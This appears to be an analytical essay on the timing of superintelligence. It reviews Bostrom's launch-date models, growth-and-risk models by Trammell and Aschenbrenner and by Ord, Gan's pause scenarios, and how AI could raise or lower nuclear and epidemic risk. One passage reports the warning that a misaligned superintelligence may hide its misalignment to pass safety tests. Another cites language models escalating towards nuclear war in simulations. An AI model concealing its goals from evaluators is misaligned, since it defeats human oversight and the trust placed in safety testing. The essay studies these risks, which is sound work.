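The paper's first model has only two options, which are to launch superintelligence immediately or never to build it. Let p be the chance that the AI kills everyone at once. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without AI and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. (In the previous section, q₀ and q₁ stood for AI risk.)

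At a constant death rate m, a person lives another 1/m years on average. Life without AI is therefore worth q₀/m₀. A launch gives a 1 − p chance of a life worth q₁/m₁, so it is the better option if

(1 − p) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀,

which rearranges to

p < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

In his main case, Bostrom assumes that new medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to 1,400. If the quality of life stays the same, a launch raises life expectancy as long as AI risk is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If AI adds only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life also becomes twice as good, the limit rises to 67%.

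The 97% limit depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one now. Discounting future years by 3% a year has the same effect as adding three percentage points to both death rates. It lowers the limit from 97% to 44%, and in the 60-year case from 33% to 15%.

### The best date

People could also wait while safety research lowers p, again at a rate of k a year. If they wait a little longer, by Δ, the chance of success rises by kpΔ, and success is worth 1/m₁ years of life. People also live through the extra time Δ. But a proportion m₀Δ of them die before the launch, and each loses an expected (1 − p)/m₁ years. Waiting pays as long as

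kp/m₁ + 1 > m₀(1 − p)/m₁,

or, after rearranging,

p > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

The rule here is almost the same as in the previous section, but the ordinary death rate replaces the background hazard d. If research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, people should launch once the risk has fallen to 19%, compared with 0.2% when d was the 0.02% hazard of extinction. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is eight months instead of more than 40 years.

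Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions one at a time. The table shows how long it is best to wait for three starting levels of AI risk, if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
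| Life after AI twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait in the second row because most of the benefit of a launch lies centuries away, while the danger is immediate. If life after AI is much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. Beyond a certain point, improving the quality of life makes little difference. Even if life after AI were infinitely good, people who discount by 3% should still wait whenever AI risk is above about 34%, because at that level of risk safety research would raise their chance of reaching that life by more than the risk of dying while they wait would lower it.

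Risk aversion means that an extra decade is worth more to someone who expects 30 years of life than to someone who expects 1,390. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He takes his figure for risk aversion from studies in health economics, but a person with that level of risk aversion would still be rather bold. With 40 years left and no discounting, they would accept a coin flip between dying immediately and living about 102 more years. Adding this much risk aversion to the first model lowers its limit only from 97% to 93%.

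### A short pause before deployment

Bostrom divides the wait into two phases, before and after a system capable enough to deploy exists, because safety research should go faster once there is a finished system to study. In one scenario the system already exists, and research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years and 2% a year after that.

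With a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years, ending exactly when the fast progress ends. This pause roughly halves the risk, so a system that began at 50% would launch at about 26%. With a starting risk of 80%, the best pause lasts 6.3 years.

If people can also speed up the first phase, the best policy is often to skip as much of it as possible. Suppose the system is 20 years away, AI risk is 50% now, and research lowers it by 5% a year until the system exists. If people kept to the normal schedule and then paused for the best length of time, the risk at launch would be about 10%. In the model, it is better to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at 26% risk, a policy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This more than doubles the risk of extinction in order to launch almost 20 years sooner.

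The policy works only if whoever builds the system stops before deploying it. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months, less than the 1.3 years the model calls for. A government ban could last longer, but it might push the work into military projects or less cooperative countries, or become permanent. A company that rushes to build the system and then can't pause loses time for safety work both before and after building it.

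Safety tests could make the length of the pause depend on evidence. In the version of the model with tests, nobody knows the initial risk, and seven values from 1% to 99% are equally likely. Developers run a test each time research removes another fifth of the risk. The system's probability of failing equals its current risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

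Testing can delay the launch or bring it forward. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15% to 17%. In both, the people in the model are better off with tests, because they launch early when the results are good and late when they are bad. Real tests might be less informative. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, warns that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with what people want, may hide its misalignment. It would then pass tests that a less capable system with the same goals would fail.

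### Changes in the death rate

The death rate could change once AI systems are nearly capable enough to deploy. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall, since such systems could help people make bioweapons or start a war, while new medicines need years of trials. The table shows the best length of pause at three death rates, in the scenario where the system already exists.

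| Starting AI risk | 1 in 40 a year | 1 in 20 a year | 1 in 1,400 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 years | 7 months | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 18 years |

Doubling the death rate shortens most pauses modestly, and only an extraordinary danger could double it. The extra 2.5% a year is about 16 times the experts' estimate for a global catastrophe from nuclear weapons and pathogens. Cutting the death rate to 1 in 1,400 has a larger effect when AI risk is high, but pauses still don't become extremely long, because safety progress slows down and people discount the future by 3% a year. If they discount it by 1.5% instead, the best pause from a starting risk of 50% is about 15 years.

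The starting annual death rate of 1 in 40 is itself too high for short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the near future, because most people alive today are far from old age. If we use 0.9%, to allow for some aging over the next decade, the risk at which people should launch falls from 19% to 7% in the simple model with 10% yearly progress. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait rises from eight months to almost ten years. Much of the case for very short delays therefore comes from simplifying the death rate to a constant 2.5%.

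The correction matters most for the young. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the paper assumes for everyone after a successful launch. They lose no safety by waiting until that rate starts to rise, although they would miss some years of a better life. An 80-year-old may have only one chance to benefit. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier still.

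### Future generations

On the impersonal view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimated that if humanity could settle the local supercluster of galaxies, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay uses up only a tiny part of the time available, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, a 10-million-year delay loses 1% of it, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

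*Astronomical Waste* also argued that the person-affecting view gives more reason to favor speed, because someone who holds it has to balance the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone. The 2026 paper puts numbers on this argument, which Bostrom made 23 years earlier, so it is less of a reversal than it may seem.

Philosophers disagree about whether the person-affecting view is defensible. The best-known objection, the non-identity problem, arises because our choices affect who will be born. Changing the date of superintelligence would change when people meet and have children, so after a few generations almost everyone would be a different person. If only existing people count, nobody yet to be born can complain about the choice. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* explains that such views seem to permit creating someone with a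 barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one. A growing number of philosophers accept that conclusion, and others have constructed person-affecting views that avoid it.

Even a modest concern for future generations greatly lowers the AI risk worth taking. In the simple model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best date for existing people is after 9.4 years, when the risk of extinction from AI is 19%. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait almost 20 years, by which time the risk is about 6%, or two-thirds lower.

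### Growth and longer lives

AI could also make people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for greater wealth. In his model, as Bostrom summarizes it, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. The acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. The society should accept much more total risk if AI also lowers death rates.

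A simplified example, using invented numbers rather than figures from Jones's paper, shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units, and AI would make everyone ten times richer. If each tenfold rise in income adds 2.3 units, a year becomes worth 8.3, and people should accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 6/8.3, or 28%. If extra money loses its value faster, so that no income could ever add more than 1 unit, the same rise might make a year worth 6.9, and the limit falls to 13%. If AI also doubles the length of life, the limits rise to 64% and 57%. Longer life matters more than wealth here because extra years lose their value more slowly than extra money does.

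### What existing people want

Existing people care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives. When Bostrom posted his paper on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, Jan Kulveit objected that people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors a later launch, but that concern for elderly parents favors an earlier one. He also suggested that AI could explain the world better than anyone does now. His only response to the wish for the world not to end was that it belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside.

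That wish may be strong enough to change the result. Another LessWrong reader imagined asking politicians about a world in which everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until death. The reader was confident that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, even though little has gone wrong on a strict person-affecting view. However, a third reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Bostrom argued that governments spend much more on current citizens than on distant generations, but a government that cares much more about the living than the unborn can still refuse a 26% chance of extinction.

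Häggström expects most people to find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to answer that they misunderstand their own interests, and he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Kulveit raised a similar worry about the surgery comparison, in which a planner seems to decide for the patient. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis of the risks. That is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but the comparison is still misleading, because a heart patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, while an 80-year-old who chooses an early launch also risks the life of a 20-year-old who has little to gain from haste.

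Häggström also objects to the paper's narrow scope, which he thinks lets Bostrom promote haste and then, if challenged, say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom answered similar criticism on LessWrong by saying that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view as his overall position. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics and so worth studying separately. The paper doesn't endorse a particular policy, and it leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, which Bostrom admitted "might never get done". But it concludes by calling surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without limiting that claim to the person-affecting view.

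### Other ways to live longer

Several LessWrong readers argued that there may be other ways to save people from death by old age besides superintelligence. Less general AI could speed up medical research, and biologists might slow aging without AI. People could also have their bodies frozen after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If one of these worked, delaying superintelligence would do much less harm to people alive today.

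Bostrom agrees that it would. He calculates that if people became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would do them about as much harm as a delay of less than ten years at today's death rates. But he noted in the discussion that progress on aging has been slow and that almost nobody signs up to be frozen. He also saw a reason to hold any pause as late as possible, since AI short of superintelligence might have found treatments for aging by then. He works out how a fall in the death rate would change the best date, but gives no probability of such a fall. For anyone who puts that probability at even 30% over the next two decades, the option of waiting is worth considerably more than the main results suggest.

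### A gamble that kills most people

One reader on LessWrong challenged the 97% limit by comparing two launches. One has a 97% chance of killing everyone, and the other is certain to kill 97% of people while the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. The first model values them equally if AI risk means the expected share of humanity that dies, which a footnote in the paper allows, instead of the chance that everyone does. The reader argued that hardly anyone would accept the second launch, so the model's approval of the first should carry little weight.

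Bostrom replied that the model shows only that average life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out risk aversion and fairness, though the later models address some of what is missing. He added that killing a random part of humanity may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected number of deaths is the same, and that the killing would leave the survivors vastly better off than the dead. His reply did not answer the reader's further point that the 3% who survive the second launch could have children and rebuild, while the first launch will probably leave nobody. The reader concluded that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first launch is worse.

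## Whether faster technological progress lowers total risk

So far the question has been when to build one technology, but there is also an argument for speeding up all of them. If today's technology is dangerous and later technology will be safer, humanity should get through the dangerous period quickly.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner, gives the most careful version of the argument. In their first model, the hazard rate for existential catastrophe depends only on the overall level of technology, which includes both dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and defenses, such as rapid vaccine development. Humanity passes through a fixed series of levels, and faster progress means less time at each.

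The argument relies on the time of perils hypothesis that risk is high now but will fall very low if humanity gets through this period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with the philosopher David Thorstad that people have mostly asserted this hypothesis without much defense, and they try to defend it in part of their paper.

### The time spent at each level

Let A be the level of technology and h(A) the hazard rate at that level. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives the total

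H = ∫ h(A(t)) dt,

and the chance of never having a catastrophe is exp(−H). We can also add up the hazard by level instead of by year. Let u(A) be the speed of progress at level A, in levels per year. A small step of size ΔA then takes ΔA/u(A) years and adds h(A) × ΔA/u(A) to the total. Summing over all the steps gives

H = ∫ h(A)/u(A) dA.

The speed is now in the denominator, so moving twice as fast through a range of levels halves the risk from that range.

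Suppose a dangerous stage of technological development lasts 50 years, with a hazard of 0.2% a year. The cumulative hazard, H, is 0.1, and the chance of survival is 90.5%. If humanity gets through the same stage in 25 years at the same annual hazard, H is 0.05 and the chance of survival is 95.1%.

People living through faster progress might think it is making them less safe. If the hazard is still rising, they reach the worst levels sooner, and the risk in the next ten years goes up. Total risk still falls, because they also leave those levels sooner.

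All this assumes that the hazard eventually falls fast enough for H to be finite. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain sooner or later. A temporary burst of progress can't change that, but a permanent increase in speed sometimes can, by making H finite.

### Standing still

In this model the worst policy is to stop progress for good. At any constant hazard, the chance of survival falls towards zero over time. At 0.1% a year, humanity has an even chance of lasting about 690 years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. Going back to an earlier level of technology doesn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the 20th century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably go wrong.

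The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that only new technology can make people safer. Governments can also reduce their arsenals, sign treaties and learn to handle crises better. If such measures cut an annual hazard of 0.2% by 2% each year, without any new technology, the total hazard over all time would be 0.002/0.02, or 0.1. The chance of surviving forever would be 90.5%, the same as for the 50-year crossing.

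Stagnation can also be the safer choice for a very long time. A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* pointed out that if the hazard is low today, more progress may mean going through a period of higher risk, a "risk mountain", before reaching safety. Suppose the hazard is 0.01% a year now, and reaching safety requires 50 years at 2% a year. Only 37% of civilizations would survive those 50 years, while 90% of those that stagnated would still exist after 1,000 years. Progress is then better only for someone who cares a great deal about what happens many thousands of years from now.

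The argument against permanent stagnation has little bearing on a pause, since ten years at an annual risk of 0.1% lower the chance of survival by only about one percentage point.

### Paying for safety

The first model gives no reason to expect later technology to be safer. The second adds a reason that goes back to a draft by Aschenbrenner (2019). Humanity may have become advanced enough to destroy itself before it became rich enough to spend much on preventing that. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, and their lives become more worth protecting. They may therefore give up more consumption for safety, so that risk would rise and then fall. Economists call this a Kuznets curve, and some have found one for pollution.

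In the 2024 paper, technology determines how much a society could consume, and a planner decides what share x it actually consumes. The rest pays for safety, for example through bans on risky production or systems that detect new diseases. The hazard rate is

h = c × A^α × x^β,

where c is a constant. In the paper's illustration α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard if x stays the same, and halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter.

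At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor and value extra consumption highly. With growth of 2% a year, the hazard also rises by 2% a year. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner begins spending on safety, and x starts to fall.

Whether the hazard then falls far enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If it is 1.5, as in the illustration, each doubling adds about 30% less than the one before. On the best path, the benefit of consuming 1% more must balance the harm from the extra risk, which is proportional to the hazard times the value of the future. When γ is above 1, that benefit shrinks towards zero as people get richer while the value of the future levels off, so the hazard must also shrink towards zero. When γ is below 1,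 the benefit and the value of the future grow together and the hazard settles above zero, so catastrophe is eventually certain. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls, but too slowly to prevent catastrophe.

In one example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the hazard is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of survival is about 65%. The chance of a catastrophe before the peak is only about 3%, so most of the danger comes afterwards, because the hazard declines slowly, eventually by 0.4% a year. The time of perils therefore lasts for centuries. If growth were permanently twice as fast, the cumulative hazard, H, would at least halve, and the chance of survival would be 81% or more.

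Faster growth also affects policy even before the extra wealth arrives. People who expect a richer future have more to lose, so a planner will accept larger sacrifices to protect it.

In the example, policy must eventually direct most of what the economy could produce to safety. In the long run, potential consumption grows by 2% a year but actual consumption by only 0.8%, so the share that people consume halves about every 58 years. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the true effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and work aimed mainly at preventing smaller disasters. Even so, the true effort is far smaller than what the example eventually requires.

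Wealth may also fail to make countries safer when they fear each other. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about the 2019 draft, objected that a government afraid of conquest will pay for dangerous weapons no matter how rich its people are. The United States, for example, was one of the richest countries in the world when it built most of its nuclear arsenal. This seems to me the most serious problem with the second model, because its planner has no rivals.

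### Safety on its own schedule

In both models, faster technological progress speeds up everything that affects the hazard. But faster technology can be disastrous if some safeguards advance on their own schedule, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner show with a counterexample. In their example, technology raises the hazard, while a separate set of policies and tools lowers it by a factor of (1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. Changes in technology do not affect that schedule.

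Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the hazard in year t is 0.01/(1 + t)^1.5. The total over all time is 0.02, which gives humanity a 98% chance of surviving forever. If technology instead grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard is 0.01/(1 + t)^0.5, which still falls every year, but too slowly for the total to stay finite. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then 54%, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 14%, and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

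The problem in this artificial example also arises in practice, because legislatures take years to pass laws and treaties can take decades. If technology advances twice as fast but lawmaking and diplomacy don't keep pace, people will reach each dangerous level of technology with weaker safeguards than they would have otherwise.

### Risky experiments

Speed also matters less for transition risks. Suppose progress requires ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, whether they take a decade or a century, and the only way to avoid an experiment's risk is not to run it.

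Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover both kinds of danger by letting the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power z. z is 0 for a pure state risk, because only the level of technology matters. It is 1 for independent experiments, because doing twice as many each year doubles the yearly hazard. It is above 1 if haste makes every experiment more dangerous. Multiplying the speed by m multiplies the total hazard H by m^(z−1). The table applies this to a stretch of progress with a 90.5% chance of survival at normal speed.

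| How the yearly hazard depends on speed | z | Survival at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (state risk) | 0 | 95.1% |
| In proportion (independent experiments) | 1 | 90.5% |
| With the square of speed (haste adds danger) | 2 | 81.9% |

A planner who responds well can make speed safer than the table suggests. With the same β and γ as before, once society has started paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as z is below 5, because some safety measures cover many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases costs the same whether it protects people from one laboratory or ten, so it costs less per experiment when the ten work at the same time. But other measures, such as protective equipment, must be bought for each laboratory, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates the savings.

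In the revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". That rate could still be lower than today's, although the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) took the revision as proof that slowing down is a mistake and that people have to outrun risk.

Suppose a stretch of progress at today's speed adds 0.08 to H from state risk and 0.02 from experiments, with z equal to 2 for the experiments. Doubling the speed halves the contribution from state risk and doubles the contribution from experiments, so the total falls from 0.10 to 0.08. At four times today's speed, the total is back to 0.10. If we swap the two starting numbers, the safest speed is half of today's. Which case is closer to reality depends on how much of the danger is state risk, which can't be worked out from the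 model.

### Speeding up AI alone

In slides for a conference in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) listed three assumptions needed for the model to support faster AI development. The first is that faster AI development will soon speed up progress in all technology. The second is that the hazard depends mainly on the level of technology, or at least doesn't rise much more than proportionally with the speed of progress. The third is that governments balance consumption and safety well. They added that the model has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular kinds of AI development.

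The first belief is becoming more plausible, since AI already helps with mathematics, software and drug discovery. The other two are harder to accept. The slides give an AI with unknown and immediate effects as an example of transition risk, which faster progress doesn't reduce. Companies may also develop stronger models faster while safety research, regulation and treaties keep their old pace, which would be closer to the counterexample than to the main model.

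The gain from a general acceleration is also small enough for a slight rise in AI risk to cancel it. In the illustration above, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises humanity's chance of survival from 65% to about 65.7%. Suppose humanity also faces a 20% AI risk, in addition to the hazard in that example. If achieving the leap by rushing AI raises that risk to 21%, humanity's overall chance of survival is slightly lower than without the leap.

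*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), applies the same accounting to AI alone. Its scenario covers the 18 months from AI that can automate all software engineering to AI that outperforms the top human experts, and uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. In this scenario, half of the risk is state risk from existing models, which builds up over time, and half is transition risk from each advance to a stronger model. Slowing down therefore adds risk unless safety researchers use the extra time well.

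One rule Gan studied guarantees customers and safety researchers shares of a company's computing power, which extends the 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, consistent with the argument for speed. Under ten assumptions about how safety research works, the same kind of rule lowers that chance by 15 to 71 points. In this scenario, slowing down could therefore reduce risk much more than it could increase it, though the 75% starting risk is a judgment that many forecasters would consider far too high.

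Gan also found that a pause can lower risk even if researchers learn nothing during it. A one-year pause at the start, when models are still fairly safe, lowers the risk by 4.7 points. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later moves through the most dangerous levels faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the same benefit of speed, though here it results from a delay. The benefit disappears if moving through those levels faster makes each advance much riskier.

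### Fixed and moving end dates

Toby Ord suggests in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that faster progress might shorten humanity's future, even if it makes life better. The usual case for progress is that life tends to improve, so reaching every improvement a year earlier makes all later years better. Ord objects that humanity will end some day, and the value of being a year ahead depends on whether the end also comes a year earlier.

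Some events that could end humanity have a fixed date, such as the death of the sun or the impact of a large asteroid. If humanity is a year further along in its development when such an event comes, it has skipped one year at today's quality of life and gained one at the final quality, which may be far higher. Other ends come when humanity reaches a certain stage of development. Ord's example is a weapon so destructive and so easy to make that extinction soon follows its discovery. In that case, a year of extra progress brings the discovery forward by a year, so people live through the same stages as before, minus one year at today's quality.

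In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, Ord gives formulas for both cases. Let v be the value of a year now and w the value of humanity's last year. Advancing progress by one year is worth about w − v if the end is fixed, and −v if it moves. If the chance of a fixed end is p, the expected gain is

p(w − v) − (1 − p)v = pw − v,

which is positive when p is greater than v/w. If the last year will be ten times as good as this one, progress is worth advancing as long as there is more than a 10% chance that the end is fixed. If life will only become twice as good, the chance has to be above 50%.

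The essay *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* argues that most of the value of the future lies in worlds that end at a fixed date, however fast they progress. A civilization that destroys itself was probably fragile, badly governed and still confined to one planet, while one that lasts until its stars burn out has had time to become much larger and better. The essay concludes that even if both kinds of end are equally likely, we should act as though ours is fixed. But Ord's formula includes only the value of the last year, not of the whole future. A long future therefore strengthens the case for advancing progress only if it makes that last year better, and a civilization that stopped improving after a few centuries would gain little from reaching that point a year sooner. The essay also concedes that self-inflicted ends might be so much more likely than fixed ones that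 they outweigh them.

Ord and the two economists seem to disagree about human-made dangers. He says that progress is bad if such a danger ends humanity, and they say that progress makes that outcome less likely. The difference comes from their assumptions. In Ord's simplest case, humanity ends when it reaches a certain level of technology, so faster progress brings the end sooner. In the economists' first model, each year at a dangerous level of technology carries its own risk, so skipping that year removes the risk. Ord notes in the chapter that skipping some risk in this way could make an advance valuable again.

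We can work out when it does. Let V be the expected value of humanity's whole future, allowing for the chance that it ends early. Skipping a year with hazard h loses the value of that year, v, but avoids a risk h of losing V. The leap is worthwhile if

hV > v.

For the leap to be worthwhile, the future has to be worth more than 1,000 years like this one if the hazard is 0.1% a year, or more than 10,000 if it is 0.01%. Anyone who hopes that humanity will last as long as a typical mammal species, about a million years, should welcome the leap in both cases, provided the danger is a state risk.

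Advancing progress is still a weak way to protect a long future. Ord estimates that moving everything forward by a year might take as much effort as all living people could give in a year. If humanity's end date is fixed and its future lasts a million years, mostly at a high plateau of value, he values such an advance about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the present dangers, which would probably take much less effort to achieve.

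### Speeding up some technologies only

Any policy a government or company adopts will help some fields of technology more than others, so the practical choice is usually which fields to help most. In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

People on both sides of the argument about progress can accept favoring protective technologies over dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down research in general. Ord wants advocates of progress to adopt the same approach if they can't show that progress as a whole is good. The approach even works in the economists' counterexample. If safeguards lower the hazard by a factor of (1 + t)³ instead of (1 + t)²,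 the fast path has a 98% chance of survival, the same as the slow path had in the original example.

This approach could lead to conclusions far from what most advocates of progress want. If progress as a whole were harmful but some parts of it were good, the other parts would be worse than the average. Ord suggests that this could be a reason to favor moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even to delay science, technology and economic growth.

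It is also hard to know in advance which technologies will be protective. The essay in favor of progress cites early nuclear physicists, who could have guessed that their research might lead to large explosives but not that it would put whole cities at risk. A method for predicting how a virus will mutate could help one laboratory design a vaccine and another design a more dangerous virus. Funders can favor the vaccine laboratory, but anyone can use the method once the laboratory publishes it.

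Slowing a technology can also push people towards a worse one. The forum post *Safe stasis fallacy* takes an example from the writer Lewis Anslow. Where campaigners stopped nuclear reactors, they unintentionally promoted coal, because power companies burned more of it to meet growing demand for electricity. Before discouraging a technology, a government therefore has to consider what people will use instead.

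Protective work is especially hard to separate from dangerous work in AI. Regulators can detect large data centers, but Gan warns that they would find it harder to tell safety research from research that makes models stronger. Some research does both. For example, a training method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably makes it safer to use but also more useful to customers, and the company can spend the extra revenue on building a stronger system.

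## How AI and the other dangers change one another

Even today's AI systems affect the chances of war and epidemics, and the threat of war affects how carefully people build AI. Yet calculations about pre-emption and timing usually treat the background hazard as fixed until somebody deploys advanced AI.

### How AI could cause a nuclear war

Nuclear deterrence works as long as every nuclear power believes its enemies could still strike back after a surprise attack. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe several ways AI could weaken that belief or cause a war despite it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for advanced AI.

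The most direct link between AI and the other dangers is preventive war. If leaders believe that the first country to build AGI could dominate all the others, a country that has fallen behind has a motive to attack before its rival finishes. The attack might begin with sabotage or missile strikes on data centers.

There are reasons to doubt that a country would attack a rival to stop its AI program. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But American leaders risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.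 The danger of nuclear war would then be greatest in the last few years before advanced AI, rather than the same every year, as it would be under a constant hazard rate.

A war could also grow out of smaller attacks. A government could use autonomous drones to do great damage without obviously crossing the line that would bring a nuclear response. The victim might eventually threaten force to make the attacks stop. Drones might also destroy command posts or nuclear weapons very quickly.

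Submarines and mobile launchers survive a surprise attack because the attacker doesn't know where they are, and AI might find them. The attacker would need near-perfect results. If it had a 90% chance of locating each of ten submarines, independently of the others, it would have only a 35% chance of locating all ten. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such a search even if a superintelligence ran it. But AI could still raise the risk of war, because a government that merely fears for its weapons may keep them ready to launch at a moment's notice and mistake ambiguous signals for an attack.

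Armed forces may also let AI advise on decisions or make them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Rivera and colleagues (2024), who found that the language models of the time had a worrying tendency to escalate towards nuclear war. An enemy might manipulate an AI adviser. If AI speeds up decisions, leaders also have less time to catch a mistake or call the other side on a hotline. A weak state that is losing ground might automate its launch decisions. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent.

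Governments can count each other's missiles but have no good way to measure each other's AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments could therefore go to war, each expecting to win.

### How AI could prevent one

AI might reduce the danger of false alarms about missile attacks. According to figures cited in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), the North American air defense command held over 20,000 first-stage conferences about possible missile attacks between 1977 and 1985. Of these, 1,152 went on to a second stage, about 130 a year. AI that combined data from many sensors might dismiss more of these alarms immediately, leaving leaders more time for the rest.

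AI could also make officers too confident that an attack warning is real. Suppose an AI system checks 130 false alarms a year and correctly rejects 99.9% of them. It will still mistake a false alarm for an attack about once every eight years. If the chance of a real attack is 0.1% a year, more than 99% of the attacks it confirms will be false alarms.

Rendall and colleagues list other possible benefits. AI could help inspectors monitor arms control agreements, and it might be less prone than people to the emotions and misjudgments that cause wars. It might also help governments make promises that they can't later break. But they also cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI that assumed its enemy was rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

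None of these authors estimates the net effect. The harmful effects seem likely to come first, because a government can fear a rival's secret AI before any such system works, while arms control monitoring requires an agreement and years of trust. A race would leave less time to reach that agreement and build that trust.

### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives a baseline risk of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Specialists and 22 top generalist forecasters considered thirteen abilities that AI might acquire, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median specialist put the risk at 1.5% a year if AI matched the best team of specialists on a test of virology troubleshooting. The generalists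 gave similar answers.

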